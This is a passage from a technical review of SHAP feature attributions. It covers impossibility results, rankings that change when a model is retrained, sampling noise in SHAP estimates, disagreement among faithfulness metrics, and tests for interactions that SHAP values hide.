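This theorem seems to conflict with one by Enouen and Liu, who state that SHAP succeeds on every hypothesis test for a class of models if and only if the class has no interactions. The models x, 1 − x and 1/2 have no interactions, yet their SHAP values at 0.5 are identical.

The two results assume different amounts of information. Bilodeau and colleagues assume the user has the attributions at one input, while Enouen and Liu treat each SHAP value as a function over all the data. For the three models, these functions are x − 0.5, 0.5 − x and 0. They are equal only at x = 0.5, so a plot of SHAP values against x distinguishes the models. A loan applicant who receives one explanation is in the situation Bilodeau and colleagues describe, and an analyst with explanations for thousands of applicants is closer to the one Enouen and Liu describe.

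The "if" half of the theorem holds because SHAP values describe a model completely when it has no interactions to divide among features. For the "only if" half, Enouen and Liu argue that SHAP obscures any interaction by mixing parts of it into the functions of single features. That is right if SHAP values are meant to show which parts of the output depend on one feature and which on several, but it would be too strong as a claim that they cannot tell models apart. By local accuracy, anyone who had the SHAP values at every input could add them up at each one to recover the model's predictions, including the effects of interactions. They would then have to look for the interactions in those predictions, because the SHAP values do not list them.

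Enouen and Liu use conditional SHAP, under which an additive model can fail to be "free of interactions". Bordt and von Luxburg's example is the model x1 + x2, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. Its second-order difference is −ρ(x1 + x2), so it has no interaction only if ρ = 0. Enouen and Liu prove more generally that when features are correlated, the models without conditional interactions are a proper subset of the additive models.

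### Irrelevant features with large SHAP values

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, define a feature's relevance using logic instead of slopes. A set of features is sufficient if keeping them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

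One of their examples is a model that outputs b when a = 1 and c when a = 0, with all eight inputs equally likely. At a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the prediction is 0. Fixing a and b guarantees this prediction, and {a, b} is the only minimal sufficient set, so c is irrelevant, but its SHAP value is 1/8. At a = b = c = 1, the minimal sufficient sets are {a, b} and {b, c}, so all three features are relevant, but a has a SHAP value of 0.

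| Input (a, b, c) | Feature | Relevant? | SHAP value | Score if v(S) is 1 for sufficient sets and 0 otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | a | yes | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | b | yes | −3/8 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | c | no | 1/8 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | a | yes | 0 | 1/6 |
| (1, 1, 1) | b | yes | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | c | yes | 1/8 | 1/6 |

An irrelevant feature can also outrank every relevant one in absolute SHAP value. In one model with four binary features a, b, c and d, the output is 1 when a = 1. When a = 0, the output is 0 if exactly one of the other three features differs from b = 0, c = 0, d = 1, and 1 otherwise. At the input (0, 0, 0, 1), the prediction is 1 and the only minimal sufficient set is {b, c, d}, so a is irrelevant. However, a has a SHAP value of −0.172, while b, c and d each have 0.120.

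Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 Boolean functions of four features. For 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on at least one input. This happened in about 10% of all combinations of function and input. A follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that functions with such problems exist for any number of features above a small minimum, but does not estimate how common the problems are in larger models.

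In the four-feature case, the output would certainly be 1 if feature a were 1. Setting a to 0 removes that certainty, so it lowers the expected output whenever some of the other features are unknown. A negative SHAP value for a therefore correctly measures how its actual value changes the expected output, averaged over orderings. Relevance is about which features can guarantee the prediction, and a is not needed for that. The dummy axiom does not force a's SHAP value to zero, because an irrelevant feature can still change the expected output when it joins a coalition that is not sufficient to guarantee the prediction.

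Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge a version of this reply to earlier criticisms of attribution methods, which is that some of these methods rank features and do not aim to select a sufficient set. They answer that a ranking with irrelevant features at the top will mislead people who use it to make decisions. It will certainly mislead anyone who reads it as a list of what guarantees the outcome. The follow-up paper describes Shapley values as failing for "rule-based explanations", which is easier to defend than saying they fail for explanation in general.

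Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give examples that predict quantities. These respond to another possible objection, that the classifiers are artificial because SHAP has to treat their class labels as numbers. One of the new models, with convenient numbers, outputs 1 whenever a = 1. When a = 0, it outputs −5 if b = 0 and 3 if b = 1. At a = b = 1, feature a alone guarantees the output, but its SHAP value is 0 and b's is 1. Adding a first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and adding it after b lowers the expected output from 2 to 1, so the two effects cancel. The paper finds the same problem in models with a limit on how fast the output can change and in smoothly differentiable ones. The reply about different questions applies to these models too.

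In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that a new value function could fix the problem with a reasonable amount of computation, because deciding which features are relevant is computationally hard for some classes of classifier. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) nevertheless proposed one in *The Explanation Game*. They keep Shapley's formula but set v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and 0 if it is not. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so it always gets 0. The last column of the table has the new scores for the switch. In the four-feature case, a gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each. The idea comes from a 1954 measure of voting power by Shapley and Martin Shubik, in which voters get credit for turning losing coalitions into winning ones.

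The new scores have substantial drawbacks. They add up to 1, so they don't divide the gap between the prediction and the reference prediction as SHAP values do. They also give no credit to a coalition of features that makes the prediction only 99% certain. For a large model, nobody can check every possible input, so the software of Marques-Silva and colleagues checks sufficiency only against a sample. If the sample is sparse, a set of features may pass only because the sample contains no counterexample.

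Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the new rankings with those from standard SHAP software, on a scale where 1 means full agreement on the top features. The average score was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 for census data and roughly 0 for handwritten digits. The researchers take this disagreement as further evidence that SHAP is flawed. But two methods that measure different things would disagree even if both were computed perfectly, so the comparison cannot show which ranking a user should want.

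### Rankings that change with retraining

So far the model has been fixed. But training usually involves randomness, and two runs on the same data can produce models that are about equally accurate and use different features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning correlated with one another. They rank features by their importance over a whole dataset, for example the average absolute SHAP value, and define the three properties as follows:

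- Faithful: if feature j has a higher importance than feature k in a model, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of local accuracy.)

The proof takes four lines. Suppose one model gives feature j higher importance than feature k, and another gives k higher importance than j. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say j. A stable ranking must then put j first for both models. But a faithful ranking must put k first for the second model, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

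Caraker and colleagues checked the argument in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, and it is correct. However, the conclusion nearly restates the assumption, because if two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no single fixed order can match both. The argument uses no property of SHAP, so it applies equally to any other importance score. Collinearity enters only through the assumption that such pairs of models exist, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on when they do.

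The paper overstates a further theorem, that opposite rankings are inevitable for any correlation above zero, provided that the training procedure treats features symmetrically. The proof assumes that each feature is equally likely to rank first, which follows only if the features are interchangeable in the data, including in how they relate to the outcome. For example, if the outcome is 3a + b, and a and b have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, a linear regression fitted to plenty of data will rank a first every time. The proof also relies on a claim that exact ties almost never happen, and the argument for that claim is informal by the paper's own account. Even for interchangeable features, the odds are equal over random draws of both the data and the seed, so chance differences between the features in one fixed dataset could make the same one rank first in every run.

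Instability does occur in practice, though. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which they describe as strongly correlated in lending data. They write that across 20 retrained models, SHAP could rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. A report on why the lender rejects applicants would then depend on the random seed. On a dataset of breast cancer measurements, the order of a correlated pair flipped 48% of the time, and a survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68%. In simulated data with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, however, correlated pairs flipped only 16% to 19% of the time, well below the "coin flip" rate in the paper's summary.

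Instability also depends on the kind of model. In gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, the feature chosen first absorbs much of the signal it shares with the others. The paper's idealised formula predicts that, at a correlation of 0.9, the model will use this feature 5.3 times as often as a correlated partner. The measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. Random forests train their trees independently, so correlated features tend towards equal use as the number of trees grows.

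None of this makes any one model's SHAP values wrong. Suppose features a and b are nearly identical, and retraining replaces the model f = a with f = b. Marginal SHAP gives all the credit to a for the first model and to b for the second, and both attributions are correct. Conditional SHAP splits the credit more evenly, but the ranking still flips. If a and b are normal with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the feature that the model uses has an average absolute SHAP value about 1.4 times the other's. Conditional SHAP gives the two features equal credit only if they are exact copies.

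Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method retrains the model many times, averages the importance scores and reports a tie when the difference is too small to be reliable. With 25 models, the flip rate in the simulated data fell to 3–4%. Recomputing SHAP on resampled data for a single model did not help, because the variation came from training, not from estimating the SHAP values.

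Let Δ be the average difference between the two features' scores, and σ the standard deviation of that difference across models. Keeping flips to 5% requires averaging over about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models, or 120 if Δ is 0.15σ. The averaged ranking describes what this kind of training tends to produce, so explaining a decision by the one model in use still requires that model's scores.

### From the worst case to a particular model

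The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that SHAP's axioms do not justify concluding that a model ignores a feature because its SHAP value is zero. A feature can have the same SHAP value in two models when only one of them uses it. This is a worst-case result, but one counterexample is enough to refute the inference as a general rule, even if it holds for many models.

The proofs do not establish how often the inference fails for models that people train. A neural network can represent the line that suddenly turns to a slope of −11.5, but training data may make that shape very unlikely. The 61.7% of four-feature functions with misranked features is a share of all possible truth tables, most of which look nothing like a useful classifier. When Huang and Marques-Silva trained decision trees on six small datasets, the share of inputs on which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one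 ranged from 3% to 59%, so a failure rate measured on one model is a poor guide to the rate on another.

A theorem may also not apply when something is known about the model. A lender that builds an additive credit model can recover each feature's curve from marginal SHAP values across applicants, although the value for a single applicant still doesn't reveal the slope. A lender that keeps one model for years doesn't need to consider rankings from retrained versions until it replaces the model. If the model wasn't constrained in advance, someone has to run it again to find out whether a SHAP value of zero hides a slope or a switch, changing the feature by itself and then together with others.

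## Testing SHAP values by changing the model's inputs

One way to check SHAP values is to change the input, run the model again and see whether the output changes as the values imply. Researchers have proposed many tests of this kind, and two of them can give opposite results for the same explanation. The tests also need accurate estimates of the SHAP values. Otherwise, a failed test may not show whether the estimates were poor or SHAP values are a poor summary of the model.

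### Repeating the calculation

Most SHAP software uses a sample of background cases and, if there are many features, a sample of coalitions, so the values vary somewhat from sample to sample. A marginal SHAP value is an average over background cases. If the values computed from single background cases have a standard deviation of s, the average over K randomly drawn cases has a standard error of s/√K. Going from 100 cases to 400 halves this error but takes four times as many model runs.

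*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such noise affects single explanations. In one example, a neural network confidently rejects a loan applicant. The first SHAP run ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same model and applicant ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

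The full study covered four tabular datasets and five types of model. For each prediction, Hwang and colleagues computed SHAP values with five background samples of 100 cases, a size common in the official SHAP tutorials, and compared every pair of results. Feature rankings often changed substantially between samples, sometimes including the top feature, even when the model was confident. Three of the datasets had only eight or ten features, few enough for KernelSHAP to include every coalition, so the disagreement there should come from the background data.

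Some measures can hide a change in feature ranking between runs. Suppose two features have SHAP values of 0.10 and 0.09 in one run, and 0.09 and 0.10 in the next. The distance between the two sets of values is only 0.014, but the leading feature has changed. Comparing the top three features, or whole rankings, shows such changes better.

SHAP values that are stable between runs can still be wrong. A common shortcut replaces the background data with cluster centres. In the study, this reduced the variation between runs, but the results could differ sharply from those based on all the training data, because changing the background changes the value function.

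Caraker and colleagues compared how KernelSHAP's noise and retraining the model affect the order of features by importance. With 50 background cases, 11% of 435 feature pairs had an unstable order, and with 200 cases 4% did. When they instead trained 20 versions of the neural network, 87% did. Hwang and colleagues, by contrast, found that on their larger datasets, sampling noise generally mattered more than retraining. The results may differ partly because Caraker and colleagues rank features by importance over a whole dataset, where errors in individual explanations can average out.

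Larger samples help but take longer to compute. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found more stable values and rankings with larger backgrounds, though it tested only one dataset and one model. Explaining 9,000 loan cases once, with 100 background cases and 1,024 coalitions, took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Someone who needs only a few explanations can repeat each one, as *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) did 20 times per case to see which features KernelSHAP selected consistently. If the gap between two features' values is smaller than the variation between runs, their order shouldn't count as evidence for or against SHAP in any later test.

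### Six tests and what they assume

Let N be the set of all features, and T(k) the set of k features with the highest attributions. Let u(S) be the model's output when a test keeps the features in S and replaces the rest. Like v, u is a value function, but the test may use different replacement values from SHAP.

| Test | Formula | Better score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | u(N) − u(N without T(k)) | High | The output depends on the top features even when the others are present |
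| Sufficiency gap | u(N) − u(T(k)) | Low | The top features can produce the output without the others |
| Deletion score | Average of u(N without T(k)) over k = 1, …, d | Low | One ranking gives the best features to remove, however many go |
| Insertion score | Average of u(T(k)) over k = 1, …, d | High | One ranking gives the best features to keep, however many stay |
| Infidelity | Average of (sum of φ(i) × I(i) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² over random changes I | Low | The effects of changing several features add up |
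| Faithfulness correlation | Correlation, over random sets S of n features, between the sum of φ(i) in S and u(N) − u(N without S) | High | Larger sums of attributions go with proportionally larger changes in output |

The deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's output as features are removed, most important first, and the insertion score is the same area as they are added, in the same order, to an input that starts with none of them. Both scores depend on whether features are ranked by signed or absolute SHAP value. For the model 3a − 2b + c at a = b = c = 1, with a baseline of 0, the SHAP values are 3, −2 and 1. Removing features from the highest signed value to the lowest gives outputs of −1, −2 and 0, so the deletion score, computed as their mean, is −1. Ranking by absolute value removes b second, which raises the output to 1, so the same correct SHAP values get a score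 of 0.

The curves also assume that the best pair of features contains the best single feature, the best three contain the best pair, and so on. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) call this property monotonicity in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* and show that additive models have it. Interactions can break it. For example, a model might output the larger of 0.6c and ab, with all three features at 1 and a baseline of 0. The best single feature to keep is c, which gives 0.6, but the best pair is a and b, which gives 1. No ranking is best on both curves, because ranking c first gives the highest insertion score, 0.73, but the order a, c, b has a better (lower) deletion score, 0.20 against 0.33.

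Infidelity treats attributions as numerical predictions of how much the model's output will change. The original formula treats each attribution as a slope and multiplies it by the size of the change in the feature. A SHAP value already covers the full change from the feature's background value to its actual value, so when testing SHAP, I(i) should be 1 for a feature that the test removes and 0 for one that it keeps. For 2a + 3b + 4ab at a = b = 1, removing a alone lowers the output by 6 and removing b alone lowers it by 7. If the test removes one feature at a time, the attributions 6 and 7 have an infidelity of 0, while the SHAP values 4 and 5 have an infidelity of 4. However, 6 and 7 add up to 13, while the model's output is 9.

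Faithfulness correlation is more lenient, because doubling every attribution leaves it unchanged. It also depends on n, the number of features removed at once. The gate model ab − ac has SHAP values of 0, 1/2 and −1/2 at a = b = c = 1. Removing a, b or c alone lowers the output by 0, 1 or −1, so with n = 1 the correlation is perfect, even though the SHAP values don't show that a turns the effects of b and c on and off. With n = 2, the SHAP values imply changes of 1/2, −1/2 and 0 for the three pairs, but removing any pair leaves the output unchanged, so the correlation is undefined.

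### Opposite verdicts on AND and OR

In both the AND and OR models, a and b each have a SHAP value of 1/2 when a = b = 1 and the baseline is 0. Because the values are tied, an explanation that names one top feature can name either one.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Output with both features | 1 | 1 |
| Output without the top feature | 0 | 1 |
| Output with only the top feature | 0 | 1 |
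| Comprehensiveness (high is better) | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficiency gap (low is better) | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction m(ab) | 1 | −1 |

The explanation of AND gets the best possible score on comprehensiveness and the worst on the sufficiency gap, while the explanation of OR gets the opposite scores. In both cases the SHAP values are exactly right by their own definition, so estimation error does not explain the scores.

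SHAP averages what a feature adds to the model's output over every order in which the features could be added. When an explanation names one feature, the two tests each measure one end of that order. Comprehensiveness is what the feature adds when it comes last, and keeping only that feature shows what it adds when it comes first. In AND, a feature adds 1 when last and 0 when first, and in OR the values are reversed. SHAP averages the two positions and gives 1/2 in both cases.

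The interaction accounts for the whole reversal. For any set T, add the comprehensiveness to the sufficiency gap and subtract u(N) − u(∅), the total change from the reference prediction. What remains is the second-order difference between T and all the other features, treating each side as a single block. For AND this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and for OR it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. In an additive model it is always 0, so of two equally long lists of features, the one with higher comprehensiveness must also have the smaller sufficiency gap. A clear disagreement between the two tests over lists of the same length is thus a sign of interactions. (Agreement doesn't rule them out, since a positive and a negative interaction can cancel.)

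If the infidelity test removes one feature at a time, AND and OR both get an infidelity of 1/4, because the SHAP value predicts a change of 1/2 and the actual change is 1 for AND and 0 for OR. The test detects an error for both models but not the direction of the interaction.

The example also shows why scores from different models aren't comparable. The two features in AND are interchangeable, as they are in OR, so every ranking of them gets the same deletion score, 0 for AND and 1/2 for OR, and the difference comes entirely from the models. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested KernelSHAP and two other methods on 32 datasets with between 4 and 1,776 features. They conclude that dataset complexity and feature distribution seem to be the main influences on explanation quality. Some of that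 influence could come from how much the models' features interact, which changes the scores whatever the explanation is. A fairer comparison scores several explanations of the same prediction, including a random ranking.

### Three metrics with three winners

Even for a single prediction, the tests can disagree about which explanation is best. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, using a model with four binary features. All four features are 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, and the model outputs 20 for the full input. The model is well behaved in that adding a feature never lowers the output. The table gives the scores of three candidate explanations on three metrics. Infidelity is calculated by removing one feature at a time, and the other two metrics are based on the top two features.

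| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency gap (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each metric ranks a different explanation best, and any two metrics disagree about the order of at least one pair of explanations. This is possible because the model has strong interactions. Removing feature 1 from the full input lowers the output by 12, by far the largest drop for any single feature, so an explanation that ranks it first scores better on infidelity. But no feature produces any output alone, and features 1 and 2 together produce an output of only 1, which is why that pair does so badly on the sufficiency gap.

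One example proves that the metrics can conflict, but it doesn't show how often they do. None of the three candidates could be a set of SHAP values, because SHAP values would have to add up to 20 and these add up to 18, 10 and 10. Evidence that the metrics conflict in practice comes from a study by Tomsett and colleagues, which Sarpong and Commey cite. In that study, several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and the method that ranked highest on one metric often ranked lowest on another.

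Shanklin and colleagues argue that these metrics measure different things. An explanation that lists income and age could mean that the prediction depends on them, that they are enough to support it, or that their attributions predict what happens when they change. They argue that calling an explanation faithful only makes sense after deciding which claim it makes, and that this should depend on how the explanation will be used. This seems right for lists of features, which are ambiguous in this way. SHAP values have a precise definition, but few readers interpret them as averages over the orders in which features can be added. A test has to match the interpretation people will act on. If a doctor will drop a blood test because it has a low SHAP value, the relevant check is how the model's output changes without that blood test.

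### Different replacements, different rankings

All six tests also depend on what replaces a removed feature. In the linear model 3a + b at a = 1 and b = 5, with baselines of 0, the SHAP values are 3 and 5. If the deletion test instead uses a baseline of 4 for b, removing b lowers the output by only 1, so the ranking that starts with a scores better than the SHAP ranking, 4.5 against 5.5. The SHAP values fail the test even though they are correct for their own baseline and the model has no interactions.

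*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) studied this dependence in two image classifiers, using more than 20,000 explanations and 11 ways to blank out pixels, including zeros, the mean colour, random noise and shuffled parts of the image. The choice of replacement changed the deletion-score rankings of attribution methods so much that a researcher could pick a replacement to favour a particular method. Insertion rankings were steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, because an insertion curve starts with every pixel blanked out. The stability may therefore reflect how quickly a method restores an image the classifier can recognise.

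The study also proves that, for linear models, the best deletion order depends on how features are removed. If removal sets a feature to zero, the order depends on each feature's weight times its value. If removal adds random noise between 0 and 1, it depends on the weights alone. (The paper makes a sign error in the second case. The noise raises each feature on average, so starting with the lowest weight gives the lowest deletion score. The paper says to start with the highest.) The two ways of removing features favour different explanation methods, even for linear models, which are the easiest to explain.

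These experiments used images, and the methods in the proof don't include SHAP, but tests on tables depend on a replacement rule in the same way. That dependence can mislead researchers about which part of a method works. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) examines image explanations based on Integrated Gradients. Several recent versions use large generative models to choose a curved path from baseline to input, and their developers report better scores than with a straight path from a black image. Those versions change both the path and the baseline. When Kavak and Wachinger kept the endpoints and straightened the path, the scores stayed as good or improved. A straight path from random noise, with no generative model, matched or beat the versions that use one on all three datasets.

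### A score below random

Ranking features worse than chance would be stronger evidence against SHAP than a disagreement between metrics. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) compares SHAP with other methods and with random rankings on ten datasets of tables, text and images, using 100 test cases per dataset. SHAP scored worse than the random rankings on insertion, where higher is better, with an average of 0.546 against 0.584. It scored better than them on deletion, where lower is better, with 0.525 against 0.571.

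The results for individual datasets are more informative than the averages. SHAP had a worse insertion score than random on eight of the ten datasets, but a better deletion score on seven. Two datasets, film reviews with 300 features and handwritten digits with 784 pixels, account for more than 80% of the shortfall in SHAP's average insertion score. On the other eight, its insertion score was less than 0.01 worse than random on average.

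Several causes could produce this pattern. The test masked features with random draws from a normal distribution, while SHAP took its replacements from 100 background cases or cluster centres, so the two used different value functions. Estimates for hundreds of features may also be noisy. And if the models contain many AND-like interactions, deletion will make an explanation look better than it is and insertion will make it look worse, as in the two-feature example. The study can't separate these causes. It does show that standard SHAP software, used in a seemingly reasonable way, can fail a basic check, and that reporting only one of the two scores would have been misleading.

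Results on smaller tables are more favourable. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested many similarly accurate models of the same data by altering their inputs. It used a rank-based faithfulness score, on which random attributions score about 0 and perfect ones 1. For Californian house prices, SHAP scored about 0.62, and the score ranged only from 0.58 to 0.66 across the models. For wine quality, with 11 correlated chemical features, both explanation methods in the study scored only about 0.3, which is well above chance but low enough that many individual features must be ranked in the wrong order.

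### Inputs unlike any real case

Impossible inputs are a problem for these tests, as they are for marginal SHAP values. The output may change a lot because the altered input was unrealistic rather than because the feature was important. In the earlier example g = a + 10(a − b), b always equals a in real cases. When both are 1, setting b to 0 raises the output from 1 to 11, so the test result depends on an input that can't occur.

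More realistic replacements can restore the information that the test meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a generative model fills in the deleted background, it will probably add more snow. In their experiments, the replacements that removed information best also tended to produce the least realistic images. Conditional removal has the same trade-off in tabular data, because the missing value can be inferred from correlated features.

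Another approach, called ROAR (remove and retrain), is to mask the features with the highest attributions throughout the dataset and train a new model on what is left. Sarpong and Commey describe it as one of the more defensible tests. If accuracy falls further than it does after masking random features, the attributions have identified useful information. Because the new model is trained on masked inputs, the drop in accuracy isn't caused by the inputs being unfamiliar.

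ROAR requires training a new model for every point on the curve. Another drawback is that it tests these new models instead of the original. Suppose the original model is f = a and b is an exact copy of a. When a is removed, the new model can learn to use b, so its accuracy doesn't change. ROAR would then give a poor score to an explanation that credits a, even though a is the only feature the original model uses. ROAR tests whether a feature carries information that the others lack, so it is closer to checking whether an explanation is true to the data than whether it is true to the model.

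### Tests that share SHAP's assumptions

A test can avoid unfair comparisons by removing features the same way SHAP did. Then u and v are the same function, and the test measures how well the SHAP values summarise it. Reconstruction R² also measures this, as the share of variation in v(S) that the values reproduce. Such tests can reveal lost interactions or poor estimates, but not whether the removal rule was a good choice, because the SHAP values and the test both use that rule.

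In the earlier example, f = a, b is a copy of a, and a = b = 1. Under conditional removal, deleting either feature leaves the output at 1, which matches their equal conditional SHAP values. Under marginal removal, deleting a lowers the output to 1/2 and deleting b leaves it unchanged, which matches the marginal SHAP values of 1/2 and 0. Each version of SHAP passes the test that uses the same removal rule, so neither result helps to choose between them.

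SHAP values have the lowest infidelity for every model if the test uses the weights from SHAP's regression to choose which features to remove, and compares only explanations whose values add up to the correct total. This is because minimising that error is one way to define SHAP values. Shanklin and colleagues prove a similar result for a proposed method of choosing the reasons in credit-denial notices. The method's Shapley-based choice always maximises a version of faithfulness correlation that uses these weights. A high rank on such a test is therefore guaranteed, though the size of the remaining error is still informative.

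Testing with several removal rules, including at least one that SHAP did not use, shows how the results depend on the rule. If an explanation does well under its own rule and badly under the others, its conclusions hold only for its own rule. Evidence that doesn't depend on a removal rule has to come from other experiments, such as interventions inside a model whose workings are known.

### Explanations made for the test

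When researchers use a metric to judge explanation methods, developers have a reason to optimise for it. Møller and colleagues, for example, train a neural network to rank the parts of an image so that the area under the insertion curve is as large as possible, on the stated assumption that this area measures faithfulness. A high insertion score then shows that the training worked, but separate tests are needed to show whether the rankings are faithful in any other sense. They report some, including one that checks whether explanations change when the model's parameters are randomised.

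Optimising for the insertion curve is not always the same as optimising for the deletion curve. Møller and colleagues show that their insertion and deletion scores carry the same information when both use the same replacement values, because their formula for the deletion curve removes the least important features first and so uses the same altered inputs as the insertion curve. Most studies remove the most important features first, which produces different inputs. In the AND model, the deletion score for this order is a perfect 0, while the insertion score is only 1/2.

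Kavak and Wachinger describe DiffIG, an image explainer guided by a reward trained to predict the explainer's test score. With this guidance switched off, DiffIG kept 96–99% of its best score, which suggests that most of its performance came from averaging over many paths. Li and Ting chose each method's settings, including SHAP's background sample, by its average deletion and insertion scores on a separate set of cases. This is ordinary tuning and gave each method a chance to do well, but it makes those scores weaker evidence of faithfulness in general. The best method in their comparison never runs the classifier on altered inputs. It measures how typical each feature value is of the predicted class, so it would give the same explanation for any two classifiers that agree on the dataset, even if they behave very differently on other inputs.

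Sarpong and Commey note in their survey that a developer can build a model whose SHAP values conceal a feature it uses. An auditor who has reason to distrust the developer therefore can't rely on SHAP values alone, even if they are stable and score well on these tests.

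## Tests for interactions that SHAP values hide

Interactions can make correct SHAP values fail a deletion or insertion test, but so can noise or mismatched replacement values. Other tests check for interactions directly. The simplest is a plot that needs no further model runs, and the most demanding require training new models. Some tests measure interactions in the model under review, while others check whether models trained on other data would have the same interactions.

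The table gives rough computing requirements for a model with 50 features, which form 1,225 pairs. These figures are for 100 background cases and an analyst who already has the SHAP values.

| Test | Extra work | What the result is about |
|---|---|---|
| Spread in dependence plots | None | The model, across many cases |
| Reconstruction R² | 20,000 predictions per explained case, for 200 coalitions | The model, at one input |
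| Additive surrogate | One prediction per case, and training one additive model | The model, on real cases |
| Second-order differences | About 17,000 predictions per explained case | The model, at one input |
| H-statistic | About 13 million predictions, for 100 cases | The model, across many cases |
| iLOCO with data splitting | 1,276 trained models | The data, as one learning algorithm uses them |
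| Independent replication | Two trained models and about 1.7 billion predictions | What one learning algorithm learns repeatedly |

### Spread in a dependence plot

A SHAP dependence plot has one point per case, with a feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Under marginal or baseline removal, if the model is additive, cases with the same feature value get the same SHAP value for that feature. Vertical spread among those cases therefore means the feature interacts with another one.

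The standard example is XOR, a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. If the bits are fair and independent, knowing one of them leaves the expected output at 1/2, so neither has a main effect. At a = 1 and b = 0, the output is 1, which is 1/2 above average, and each bit gets a SHAP value of +0.25. At a = b = 1, the output is 0, and each gets −0.25. A plot of a's SHAP values against a therefore has points at +0.25 and −0.25 for both values of a. A trend line through them is flat at zero, although flipping a always changes the output.

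Local accuracy reveals little about a single explanation, but it helps when all the plots are read together. If no plot has vertical spread, each SHAP value depends only on its own feature. Because these values add up to the prediction, the model must be additive on the plotted cases. A single plot without spread is not enough to show this. Suppose the data for the gate model ab − ac contain only cases where b = c. With a baseline of 0, the SHAP value of a is (ab − ac)/2, which is always 0 in these cases. But at b = 1, the SHAP value of b is 1/2 or 0, depending on a, so the plot for b does have spread.

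Spread can also appear without any interaction in the model. Conditional SHAP can produce it for an additive model when the features are correlated. Drawing a new background sample for each case creates spread by shifting the reference prediction. Few cases share an exact value of a continuous feature, so the analyst has to group nearby values, and a steep curve creates some spread within each group.

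The plot doesn't show which other feature is involved in the interaction. Analysts often look for it by colouring the points by a second feature, but Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, point out that colour patterns are hard to read when the interactions are complex. Their method, GADGET, automates the search by repeatedly splitting the cases, one feature at a time, choosing the split that leaves the least spread in the two parts.

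In one simulation by Herbinger and colleagues, the outcome is x3 plus 3·x1 when x3 is positive, and x3 minus 3·x1 otherwise. The two slopes cancel, so x1 appears to have no effect on average. In a SHAP dependence plot of this function, the points for x1 would form two crossing lines with slopes of 1.5 and −1.5. Herbinger and colleagues trained a neural network on 500 cases and applied GADGET to a related plot, which shows how each case's prediction changes with x1. A single split near x3 = 0 removed almost all the spread.

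### Reconstructing the output for other coalitions

The reconstruction test checks whether SHAP values add up correctly for coalitions other than the full one. It draws coalitions S at random, runs the model to get v(S) for each, and compares this with the reference prediction plus the SHAP values of the features in S:

R² = 1 − [ sum over S of (v(S) − v(∅) − sum of φ(i) for i in S)² ] / [ sum over S of (v(S) − mean of v)² ]

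The coalitions should be new, because KernelSHAP has already fitted its values to the ones it sampled. If the model has no interactions and the SHAP values are accurate, R² is 1.

For the gate model at a = b = c = 1, the reconstruction is off by 1/2 for four of the eight coalitions, so the squared errors add up to 1. The true value is 1 for one coalition, −1 for another, and 0 for the other six, so the squared deviations from the mean add up to 2. The SHAP values therefore reproduce only half of the variation (R² = 0.5), even though local accuracy holds exactly.

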